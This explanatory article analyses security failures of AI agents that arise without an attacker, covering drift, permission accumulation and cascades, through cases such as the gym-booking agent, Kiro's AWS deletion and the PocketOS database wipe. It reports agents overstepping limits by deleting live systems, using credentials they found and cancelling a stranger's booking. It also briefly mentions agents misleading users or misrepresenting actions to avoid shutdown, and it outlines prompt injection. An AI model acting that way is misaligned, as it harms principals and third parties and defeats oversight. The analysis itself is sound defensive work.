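# AI agent failures that create security risks without an attacker: behavioural drift, permission accumulation and cascading failures

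## Agents, permissions and failures without an attacker

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It plans a step, carries it out, reads the result and goes on to the next. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents, and individuals let them handle email and bookings. Because an agent acts on real systems, its mistakes can delete a database, send a password to the wrong place or take a service offline, even when nobody attacked it or intended the damage.

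Such accidents can happen when an agent's behaviour drifts from what people intended, when it accumulates more permissions than its work requires, or when one agent's error spreads to others.

### The loop and the permissions behind it

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an analysis that the Australian government funded, treat the loop as the thing that makes an agent. The model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools, and observes the outcome, which then feeds the next plan. (By "plans" they mean only that the model produces output that would count as planning if it came from a person.)

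The model produces only text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions. Suppose someone asks an agent to move a meeting. The harness gives the model the request and descriptions of two tools, one that reads a calendar and one that edits it. The model replies with text that names the reading tool and a date. The harness runs the tool and gives the model the calendar entries. The model then names the editing tool, and the exchange continues until the task is done. A harness can also pause before certain actions and ask a person for approval. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

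The calendar changes only if the calendar system allows it. A permission is something a system lets an agent do, such as read a file or delete a database. To use a permission, the agent presents a credential, which is a key, token or password that proves its holder has that permission. The system checks the credential but not the reason for the request, so it can't distinguish a deletion the principal wanted from one that came from a misreading.

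Security people insist on least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the permissions its current task needs, for only as long as it needs them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by six national cyber agencies and released in May 2026, describes two ordinary breaches of the rule: a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asked, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Either might run for years without trouble, but if it errs, its excess permissions widen the blast radius, which is everything that a single mistaken action or misused credential could damage. The agencies warn that lapses in managing privileges can change the impact of a buggy agent "from minor to catastrophic".

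### When a mistake is a security incident

*General controls*, from OWASP, an open community of software-security specialists, lists the three usual aims of security among the protection goals for AI systems. Confidentiality means only people with a right to information can access it. Integrity means data and systems change only in authorised ways. Availability means people can use them when they need to.

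None of these definitions requires an attacker. An assistant that forwards a salary file to the wrong mailing list breaches confidentiality, just as a thief would by stealing it. An agent that overwrites customer records breaches their integrity, and one that deletes a live database compromises availability and probably integrity.

Other accidents do no visible harm at first but leave a system vulnerable to attack. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime. The agent disables security updates because they require reboots. It meets its objective, but the flaws that the updates would have fixed remain for attackers to exploit.

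Organisations have often assigned harm that a system causes on its own to one team and harm that an adversary causes to another. OWASP's 2026 report on agent governance rejects this split for systems with autonomy and tools, according to Cyber Security News. That seems right, at least for agents that respond to an obstacle by looking for another route, because they look a lot like intruders to the system they are acting on. There is still a case for the split, and for keeping the word "security" for adversaries, because an adversary looks for the weakest point and adapts to the defence, which a bug in ordinary software doesn't do.

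### The gym-booking case

On 10 August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC News published the story of a man it called Andrew, who used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, as a personal assistant. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* retells it in some detail. Andrew asked the agent to book his morning classes, and it got around the gym's restrictions and booked classes months ahead, outside the permitted period.

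Andrew also told the agent that he was fourth on a waiting list. A flaw in the gym's booking software let one customer cancel another's place through its programming interface, the channel other programs use to send it requests. The agent sent a cancellation for the person at the head of the list, reported that it "actually went through", and told Andrew that he was now third. When he asked it to put the other customer back, it replied that it couldn't.

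Accounts differ on what Andrew asked for, and the difference affects who is at fault. Information Age reports that he asked whether the agent could move him up, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked it to do so. Some of the fault is his if he gave an instruction, but if he only asked a question, the agent answered it by experimenting on a live system with a stranger's booking. He did not approve the removal of another customer in either account, a point that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) makes in its notice on the case. The Directorate classifies the case as specification gaming, which means meeting the literal objective in a way that conflicts with what the user meant.

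In security terms this was a breach of integrity, because the agent changed the waiting list in a way that nobody with authority over it had approved. Nobody had given the agent permission to cancel other people's places, but it discovered that the system allowed it to.

The evidence for the story is thin. It consists of Andrew's account and messages from his agent, and he works for a company that sells AI products, which made many readers doubt it. The Directorate's notice refers to the ABC report, so it is hardly independent confirmation. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that any harness could have done this, but that the latest models from the top laboratories usually refuse such behaviour. Still, nothing in the story requires an unusual capability. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio called the user's goal the trigger, the agent's autonomy the accelerant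 and the gym's broken authorisation the vulnerability. A working authorisation check on cancellations would have protected the stranger's place whatever the agent tried.

### Drift, accumulation and cascades

Behavioural drift is an agent's gradual departure from what its principal intended, without an attacker causing it. It tends to develop over longer tasks, so the gym agent, which overstepped within a couple of requests, is at most a borderline case. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and Reid and colleagues list losing track of the task over longer contexts among the known weaknesses of language models. An agent that has drifted into working around obstacles may acquire credentials that nobody meant it to have, and may pass its mistaken assumptions on to other agents.

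Permission accumulation is the growth of an agent's usable permissions beyond what its tasks need. An administrator may grant too much access, another agent may delegate its own, or the agent may inherit a role or find access that nobody intended it to have. Excess permissions let a drifting agent continue without being denied access, and they increase the damage when another agent passes it an error.

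In a cascading failure, other agents accept one agent's error, and the error spreads or grows. The first mistake, called the seed error, travels through handoffs, the points where one agent passes work or information to another. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) sketches an example from cyber defence. A detection agent misreads harmless network traffic as the start of an attack. The defence agents that receive its alert treat it as authoritative and begin isolating networks and shutting down services, so the organisation causes its own outage. A cascade can also change how agents behave later if they store the error in memory, and a handoff that passes on the error may also pass on a credential.

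Reid and colleagues distinguish a risk factor, a condition that makes failure more likely, from a failure mode, a specific way in which the system fails. Accumulated permissions are a risk factor here, and may never harm the organisation. A cascade is a failure mode. Drift could be either, depending on whether the changed behaviour has broken anything yet. The distinction matters in real incidents, because an investigator who finds an over-privileged agent has explained the size of the damage but not necessarily what triggered it.

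### How the six agencies and OWASP classify these failures

Two US agencies and counterparts from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It sorts the risks of agents into five categories, each of which includes both accidents and attacks. The examples below come from that paper.

| Category | Without an attacker | With an attacker |
|---|---|---|
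| Privilege | An agent inherits a role by mistake and can delete critical records | An intruder takes over a minor tool and gains a procurement agent's access to contracts and payments |
| Design and configuration | An outdated list of allowed resources lets an agent reach too far | An intruder exploits an approval that the system checked only at start-up |
| Behaviour | An agent disables security updates to maximise uptime | An insider asks a patching agent to "clean up" the firewall logs as well |
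| Structural | Agents keep replanning and handing off vague subtasks until resources run short | Someone publishes a malicious tool under a name like that of a real one |
| Accountability | A payment goes wrong and nobody can tell which agent in the chain erred | A compromised agent uses its tools to move data out unseen |

Permission accumulation falls mostly under privilege and partly under design and configuration. Cascading failures fall under the structural category. Drift has no category of its own and fits best under behaviour, although the agencies' recommended controls include monitoring for "goal drift".

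The agencies' terminology suggests an attack even for failures that don't need an attacker. They use "privilege compromise" for any case in which an agent gains more access than its function needs. The causes they give are misconfiguration, overly broad entitlements and unintended inheritance, none of which requires an intruder. They also write of "scope creep attacks", but they illustrate scope creep with the calendar bot and the email assistant, which are badly set up rather than attacked.

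Each category comes with a worked scenario, and three of the five depend on a malicious actor. The accountability scenario has none. The structural scenario starts as an accident, when a small coordination flaw makes agents repeatedly replan and hand off work. Some agents invent output, and others accept it as true. An agent then picks a tool that is "malicious or misconfigured", and the agencies don't specify which. The scenario ends in cascading failures of availability, integrity and confidentiality.

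About half a year earlier, in December 2025, OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with contributions from more than 100 specialists. Three of the ten entries cover this topic.

- **Identity and privilege abuse.** "Abuse" suggests an abuser, yet TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the entry as agents that "unintentionally reuse, escalate, or leak inherited credentials or access". Sotiropoulos, who co-led the work, gives an example with both elements. A coding assistant holds a powerful token for a code repository, and the token leaks to a lesser agent during a handoff. That much is accident. An attacker then sends the lesser agent a crafted request, and it makes a private repository public or deletes it.
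- **Cascading failures.** Sotiropoulos defines these as the spread of "a single fault or malicious event" across linked agents, so the mixture is explicit. Snyk's *Cascading Failures*, a training lesson from a security company, takes the same line: the way a fault fans out defines the category, whatever its origin.
- **Rogue agents.** The short definition on Sotiropoulos's slides covers "compromised or malicious agents", which would leave accidents out. His fuller explanation adds behavioural drift as a cause. The example, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, also use, is an agent on the coding platform Replit that invented a maintenance task for itself and deleted a production database. Nobody had compromised it.

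Mixing the two makes sense for a defender, since a narrower permission limits the damage in either case, but it makes the lists a poor guide to how often agents fail without an attacker. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, from June 2026, focuses even more on attacks. Six of the seven failure modes it adds assume an adversary or a compromised component. The seventh, in which an agent reveals its own internal workings, can result from an ordinary request. The additions draw on a year of work by Microsoft's red team, which plays the attacker, so its findings were likely to include few accidents.

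### Where prompt injection and scheming begin

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. Sotiropoulos describes an email with a hidden request that makes the agent send earlier messages and attachments to an outsider when the user asks for a summary of the thread. An accident can involve the same permissions and perhaps the same damage, but nobody planned it.

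Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports that injection remains the larger problem by count in OWASP's 2026 governance survey. But the survey draws on published software vulnerabilities, vendor advisories and breach reports, and an agent that deletes its own principal's files may well produce none of these.

A confused deputy is an agent that uses its own permissions to carry out a request from a party that lacks them, and this can happen with or without an attacker. In the agencies' example, a malicious insider asks the patching agent to delete firewall logs. A colleague who did not know what the logs were for could make the same request and get the same result, but only the colleague's case would be an accident.

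Deliberate scheming differs from an accident because a scheming model would pursue an aim of its own against its principal's wishes and hide that it was doing so. The agencies mention something close to this under behaviour risks, where they describe systems that misrepresent their actions to avoid shutdown. Scheming and accidents can be hard to tell apart from outside. Sotiropoulos describes the Replit agent as giving misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion. It could have been concealing the deletion or filling a gap with something plausible. The gym agent is easier to classify, since it told Andrew what it had done and admitted that it could not undo it. The OpenAI test agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026 are harder to classify. Axios reported that they first swapped exploits and credentials with one another without human direction.

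## Outages at Amazon and PocketOS: agents with more access than the task needed

The gym agent could cancel a stranger's booking only because the gym's software had a flaw. Two more serious accidents happened without such a flaw. In December 2025 an agent at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, reportedly deleted a live system using the permissions of the engineer running it. In April 2026 an agent at PocketOS, a small software company, deleted the company's main database using a credential found in a file. Both times the receiving system confirmed that the credential was valid and carried out the deletion.

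### The Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers what they are spending, stopped working in mainland China for 13 hours. AWS wrote an internal postmortem, but most of what outsiders know comes from a February 2026 Financial Times report, which drew on four people familiar with the matter, and from Amazon's replies to it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account. Engineers allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

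An environment is the set of servers, settings and connections that a service runs on. Engineers often describe a cloud environment in a template, which a program can use to build it again. When a test copy goes wrong, deleting and rebuilding it may well be the quickest repair. If the environment runs a live service, though, customers can't use that service until the rebuild finishes. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, writes that Kiro deleted the environment through CloudFormation, AWS's tool for building from templates. Quinn, a consultant on AWS bills and a sharp critic of the company, gives no source for this detail, but it fits the quoted plan.

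Amazon and its employees largely agree on how Kiro was able to do this. An engineer at AWS works through a role, a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a session. When the engineer starts an agent inside that session, the agent's commands use the session's credentials, and the receiving system treats them as the engineer's own. The Financial Times' sources said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. Kiro could therefore delete Cost Explorer's environment because the engineer could, and nobody had to decide separately that it should be able to.

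The engineer had too much access because of a mistake. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. In an interview for the opinion column *What really caused that AWS outage in December?* (2026), a spokesperson added that the engineer thought the role was narrower than it was. If that is right, the faulty role also weakened human review, since an engineer who thinks an agent can't touch anything important has little reason to read its requests closely.

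A second person should normally have approved the change, but according to the employees' account in Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*, the engineers did not need that approval. Neither side has explained the exemption. Amazon may have treated Kiro as an extension of the engineer using it, so that the engineer's own approval was enough. Or the usual review may have covered only changes that engineers submitted as code, and not commands that they or their tools ran directly on a live system. Amazon later promised "mandatory peer review for production access" (access to the live systems that customers use), which suggests a gap of that kind. But as The Stack observed, the company did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether it meant access by agents.

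### "User error" and "AI error"

Amazon attributes the outage to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Quinn reads this as Amazon blaming its engineers to protect a product.

Amazon's argument has some force, because access controls are supposed to hold no matter who or what sends the request. On Amazon's account, if the role had been as narrow as the engineer believed, Kiro's attempt to delete the environment would have failed. With the role as it was, a careless script or a tired engineer could also have deleted it. Kiro requests authorisation by default, so somebody presumably either approved the action or had configured Kiro not to request it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that AI's involvement was a coincidence and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with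 AI tools. If all this is true, withdrawing Kiro would leave the faulty role in place for the next tool.

The employees' account doesn't contradict what Amazon says about the role, but they object to who made the decision. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention", and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* adds, citing the same unnamed sources, that Amazon was aiming for 80% adoption of AI, which may help explain why the engineers didn't intervene.

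The role made the deletion possible, but Kiro chose to do it. An ordinary script deletes an environment only if someone wrote that step into it, whereas an agent told to "fix this" can decide on a deletion by itself. Amazon's point about other tools shows that the outage could have happened without an agent, but not that using an agent made no difference to the odds. The company has published no figures on how often its AI tools and its engineers make mistakes. Amazon therefore seems to be right about the role, but its claim that the cause was "not AI" seems unconvincing.

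The two explanations call for different fixes. If the problem was the role, Amazon should check its roles, narrow them and teach engineers what permissions they include. That would have prevented this outage, but not the next one if the operator is a senior engineer whose job includes rebuilding live systems. A role that suits that engineer can still be far too broad for an agent fixing a minor fault. If the problem was the agent's decision, the agent needs a narrower role than its operator's, or someone else has to approve any destructive action. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, goes further, arguing in TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production at all, with or without AI.

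Amazon's remedies included staff training and mandatory peer review. Peer review also catches people's bad decisions, so The Decoder goes a little too far in finding it awkward that Amazon added these safeguards only after what the company calls simple user error. Still, peer review doesn't narrow a role's permissions. A reviewer judges whether a proposed action is sensible, and in this case Kiro proposed the action.

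Several facts remain in dispute or unknown:

- Whether Kiro deleted the environment. TechTarget points out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied it. The opinion column reports that AWS has since confirmed the deletion, but the AWS remarks it quotes are only about permissions and authorisation.
- What Kiro asked and what the engineer answered, which AWS would not tell the columnist. If the engineer read a plan to delete the environment and agreed to it, "user error" is a fair name for the decision as well as for the role. If the engineer agreed to something vaguer, or had turned the requests off, much more of the decision was Kiro's.
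- How big the outage was. Amazon's public statement puts it in one of 39 regions worldwide. The statement it sent to The Decoder puts it in one of two regions in mainland China, and Quinn says Cost Explorer went down for the whole of AWS's separate Chinese network. Amazon calls the interruption "brief" but gives no length of its own.
- What happened in a second incident. The Financial Times reported an earlier outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon. So the second incident seems to have been real, and the argument is over which part of the company it hit.

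How companies label such accidents also affects how many can be counted. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) records both the outage and Amazon's denial, and its automatic classification lists AI as the main cause. If employees had not spoken to a newspaper, the outage would probably have been recorded only in Amazon's files, as a misconfigured role.

Amazon used the same defence again in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four high-severity incidents on Amazon's retail website in one week, including six hours in which shoppers could not check out. According to the Financial Times, an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but the reference disappeared before the meeting to discuss it. Amazon replied that AI tools were involved in only one incident, in which an engineer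 followed bad advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

That agent needed no excess permissions, because the engineer acted on its advice. Amazon maintains that the cause was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own description of the advice. But it also concedes that its systems let the engineer's error have a "broader impact than it should have". That concession is more useful than deciding whether to blame AI, because nothing stopped the mistake from spreading, whoever made it.

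### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On 25 April 2026, the day after the accident, its founder, Jer Crane, published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage on which a database keeps its data. The volume was at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS. Deleting it required a Railway credential, so the agent searched for one and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single request, which identified the volume by a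 string of letters and digits, with nothing to mark it as production. Railway deleted the volume at once. Crane puts the time at nine seconds, too short for anyone to step in.

Crane calls the credential a Railway token, and so does Mahmoud Abdelwahab in Railway's public response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, although news reports have disagreed about which provider issued it. The token was on the user's own machine. PocketOS had created it to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which its services appear.

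Crane and Railway disagree about why a token for web addresses could delete a database. Crane writes that nothing warned him of this when he created the token, and that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to a workspace, a single project or a single environment, but that this one covered the whole account, the widest scope available. He concedes that Railway's process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

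Railway is presumably right about what its product offered. But these narrower tokens limit where the holder can act, and Abdelwahab mentions no ordinary token that limits which actions the holder can take there. A token confined to staging would have protected the production database. However, Crane wanted a token for managing the web addresses of live services, which would have had to work in production and could presumably have deleted the volume too. His complaint is still partly right, because going by Railway's own list, he could not have created a token that did only that job.

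When Crane asked the agent afterwards why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments shared the volume. This "confession", which many readers took as the most important part of the story, is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because a model asked to explain a mistake produces a plausible explanation from the text in front of it, much as it produces any other answer. The guess is believable mainly because the rest of the record shows that the agent was working in staging and trying to fix something there.

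In its reply, the agent also quoted a rule from its instructions that forbade destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asked for them. (Git is a program that tracks versions of code.) Read literally, the rule doesn't cover a request to a cloud company. Most people would see that a ban on overwriting code applies even more strongly to deleting a database, and the agent acknowledged this in its reply, after the event. Crane treats the episode as a plain violation of explicit rules, but the rule might equally have been too narrow. That would also be worrying, because nobody can list every destructive command in advance.

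### What PocketOS lost and got back

The deletion seemed to have erased the backups too. Crane read in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and the latest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his client firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

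Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's post of 27 April announcing that Railway had recovered the data, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all of it back. Crane wrote his long account earlier, so any retelling that relies on it alone wrongly describes the loss as permanent. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site. He doesn't specify which copy the data came from. The backups didn't help Crane's customers that weekend, because nobody could reach them while people were waiting at the counter.

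### The two deletions compared

| | Cost Explorer | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the excess access | Kiro inherited the role of its operator, who thought the role was narrower | Cursor's agent discovered a token that covered the whole Railway account |
| What the agent inferred | Rebuilding the environment was the best course | Deleting a volume would fix a mismatch and, by its later account, affect only staging |
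| Missing check | A second person's approval | A confirmation or delay for deletions by programs |
| Loss | One cost-tracking service in mainland China, for a reported 13 hours | Three months of customers' records, until Railway recovered them within about three days |

These two agents got their access in one step, though access can also build up slowly through approvals and delegation. Kiro inherited its access from the engineer's role, so anyone who opened that role could have listed what the agent would be able to do, and AWS could have given it a narrower one. A similar list for the PocketOS agent would have left out Railway, because Crane describes no decision to give the agent access to it. In practice the agent had the permissions of every credential in every file it could open, and few companies keep an inventory of such credentials.

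The token was a hazard even before the agent used it, because any person or program on that machine could have done the same. But a developer with a login problem in a test system would rarely search unrelated files for a token. A developer who decided to delete the volume might well have used Railway's website, where customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion. The agent used Railway's API, which had no such delay at the time.

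Both agents treated deletion as a way to fix a problem. Abdelwahab argues that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, that this interpretation can drift, and that agents often can't reliably tell staging from production. Railway has an interest in this explanation because it shifts attention from Railway's interface to the agent, but the sequence of events at PocketOS supports it. "Drift" may be too strong a word, though, because neither record shows an agent's conduct changing gradually. Each incident looks more like one bad inference during a short job.

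Both cases had safeguards that might have stopped the agent, but they depended on a user's judgement or the agent's compliance. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but its users decide which actions it can take, and a person can approve a request without understanding it. PocketOS relied on written rules, which Crane came to see as "advisory, not enforcing". Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester Research, told TechTarget much the same about guardrails on AI coding tools in general.

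It is also unsafe to assume that people will catch an agent's mistakes. TechTarget also cites a SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers, in which 96% did not trust AI-generated code to be correct but only 48% always checked it before committing it (adding it to the project's record). The figures are only suggestive here, because SonarSource sells a tool for checking code and reviewing code is a different job from approving a live command.

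How much each company lost had little to do with how badly its agent behaved. Kiro took down a service for viewing bills, and Amazon says no customer enquired about the outage. At PocketOS, a single request from the agent left small firms across the country without their bookings. That data would have been lost permanently if Railway had not still had a copy, which is the same kind of protection as separate backups and delayed deletion.

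Amazon and Crane also divided the blame between people and software differently. Amazon, which makes and sells Kiro, blamed the user. Crane, who was the user in his case, blamed Cursor and Railway and said little about his own company's decision to keep a powerful token in a file. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* relayed a report in the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that an agent with access to a production server had deleted a finished season of the competition show *The Challenge*. Like Amazon, the broadcaster TV4 blamed people, attributing the loss to "the human factor" and not to AI. The backup system had also failed, so the makers have to cut the season again from the raw footage.

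## How an agent's permissions grow over time

Kiro and Cursor got their excess access in one step, but other agents accumulate it over months through separate decisions. Each decision looks reasonable to the person making it, but nobody decides that the agent should have the combined access. For example, an administrator gives the agent access to a database for one job and forgets to revoke it, or a developer tired of a prompt clicks "don't ask again".

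### Access that outlives the task

Suppose an agent has to write to one of a company's 40 databases for 15 minutes a day. An administrator who doesn't want to arrange this every morning gives the agent a standing credential that works at all hours for all 40 databases. The agent can now reach 40 times as many databases as its task needs, for 96 times as long, which gives it 3,840 times as much access as it needs. Limiting the credential to the right database would still leave the agent with 96 times as much access as it needs, and limiting it only to the right 15 minutes would leave it with 40 times as much.

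This ratio measures exposure, not risk. One database may hold salaries and another only test data, and an agent that runs for 15 minutes a day does nothing with its access in the other 1,425. But the credential still works during those minutes for any person or program that finds it, as Cursor found the PocketOS token. The agent may not have started with access to all 40 databases. Each time somebody adds a database for a single job and never removes it, the agent's exposure grows by another 96 times the daily need.

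Permissions can also accumulate within a single task. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, describes a coding agent that has to carry a timeout setting from one file of a program into another. It starts with access to the first file and its tests, gets access to the second file when it needs it, and should lose that access once the tests pass. Santos-Grueiro built a monitor that withdraws the access at that point, and compared it with a system that granted the same access at the same times but never withdrew it. The monitor rejected all ten later attempts to reuse expired access, and the other system allowed all ten. This difference follows almost directly from the design, and it doesn't show how often an agent would reuse old access by itself. The more useful result is that the agent completed the tasks equally well under both systems.

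Organisations have a further reason to leave old permissions in place. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, a company checks a procurement agent's permissions only when it deploys the agent, and other agents gradually come to rely on the agent's output. Narrowing the agent's access could then break something that depends on it, while leaving the access unchanged causes no visible problem.

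### Approving by habit

Many agents ask a person before they act, so their permissions grow partly through that person's answers. The best data on this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked before running a command or changing a file. That month, an automated check became the default on several plans. Before then, users could approve each action or choose what Anthropic calls full auto-approve, which let a whole session run without asking.

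Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looks at how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. It covers all interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025, grouped by how many sessions they had completed. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. People with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns (a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops), while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

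Anthropic concludes from both pairs of figures that people change their method as they gain experience. Beginners check every step, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. The first pair alone could also suggest that people get careless, but users who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less often, and experienced users interrupt more. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, provides some outside support. It found that people frequently interrupt Claude Code and even more often send corrections after it has finished a turn. They did both at substantial rates even when they left all the code to the agent.

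But the rise in interruptions doesn't necessarily mean that users were paying more attention. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and has little need to interrupt, so switching to auto-approve would by itself raise the interruption rate. Anthropic acknowledges this, and adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Selection could also explain part of the rise in auto-approval. Anyone who reached 750 sessions between late September and mid-February averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have been readier to trust an agent from the start, while more cautious people never got that far.

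Users' reasons for interrupting matter more than how often they interrupt. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was "slow, hanging, or excessive". Other common reasons were that users had enough help already, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their requirements. "Excessive" might include some dangerous actions, but otherwise users were interrupting to steer the work. A developer who follows the code closely may never check which credential a command uses.

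Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives more direct evidence on permissions. It reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless and even an attentive user would approve nearly all of them. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do read some of what they see.

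The company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers to find out whether people read permission prompts. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

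The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had nothing of their own to lose, so developers at work would probably catch more. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing the prompts, so it had an interest in the prompts performing poorly. Still, low stakes don't easily explain the decline, because the stakes were just as low at the start. Both readings of the February figures therefore seem to be true, since users probably get better at directing an agent's work while paying less and less attention to individual permissions. The loss of attention matters more for permission accumulation.

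Habit also leads people to grant lasting permissions in their settings. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets it run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without asking. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which gives nearly the same access because a Python script can delete files or send requests to a cloud service. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

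A rule like that stays in force until somebody deletes it. A developer who wrote one in May to run a single test script still has it in August, when the machine may hold new credentials. Interrupting the agent at the right moments doesn't help much, because the rule also applies when nobody is watching.

Users also give agents access more directly. Anthropic found that when Claude stopped on its own, 12% of the time it was to request missing credentials, tokens or access. These requests are reasonable, since the agent can't finish without the missing item. But a user who pastes in a token to get past an obstacle is unlikely to revoke it later.

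Some users also can't tell how much they have approved. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June. When the user had selected "Needs approval", Claude sometimes had a model review an action instead, without telling the user, and it created an email draft that way. A draft is fairly harmless, but the setting was supposed to require the user's approval. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if people's approvals are only a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the organisation's policy states.

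### New tools and shared accounts

When a team connects a new tool to an old agent, the new permissions combine with those it already had. Suppose an agent can read customer records, and somebody adds an email tool to send appointment reminders. Neither permission is alarming by itself, but together they let the agent send customer records to strangers. Someone who reviewed only the email tool would miss this, because the danger depends on what the agent could already read.

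Often nobody reviews an agent's permissions. The agencies describe a scenario in which a company attaches an outside scheduling component to its customer-support agent without checking the component's privileges, and gives it broad access at start-up. An intruder later exploits the component, but the agent had the excess access before the intruder arrived. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that developers are tempted to give an agent a broad set of tools and credentials at the outset because its flexibility makes it valuable.

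*SkillScope* (2026) analysed 68,312 skills, which are add-on packages that teach an agent a new kind of job, and confirmed that 6,590 of them, just under 10%, include actions that the user's task doesn't require. The figure is a rough measure because it counts the skills available, not the ones people install, and a few popular skills could matter more than thousands of obscure ones.

Agents that share a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, also share its permissions. If one agent reads invoices and another deletes old backups, their shared account needs both permissions, so the invoice reader can also delete backups. Any permission added for one agent becomes available to all the others. If 40 agents share an account and each needs a different database, the account's credential gives every agent access to all 40.

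Shared accounts also make permissions hard to remove. If the company retires the agent that deletes backups, someone has to confirm that no other agent needs that permission, and the logs may show only the account name. Reid and colleagues list shared accounts as one reason an organisation can identify the agent at fault but not the person responsible for it. They also advise against letting agents use their principals' own credentials, which would have ruled out Kiro's arrangement at Amazon.

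### Delegation and the confused deputy

An agent may hand part of its task to another agent, often a sub-agent that it starts for that purpose. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sub-agents inherit the permission rules of the conversation that started them, although most get a smaller set of tools. A broad rule that a user wrote for one agent can therefore apply to several.

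Delegation also hides where a request came from. A sub-agent receives its supervisor's instruction in the place where the user's message would normally be, so, as Anthropic explains, the task looks fully authorised to the sub-agent. If the supervisor misread the user, the sub-agent has no original request to compare the instruction with. Reid and colleagues write that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever is prompting them.

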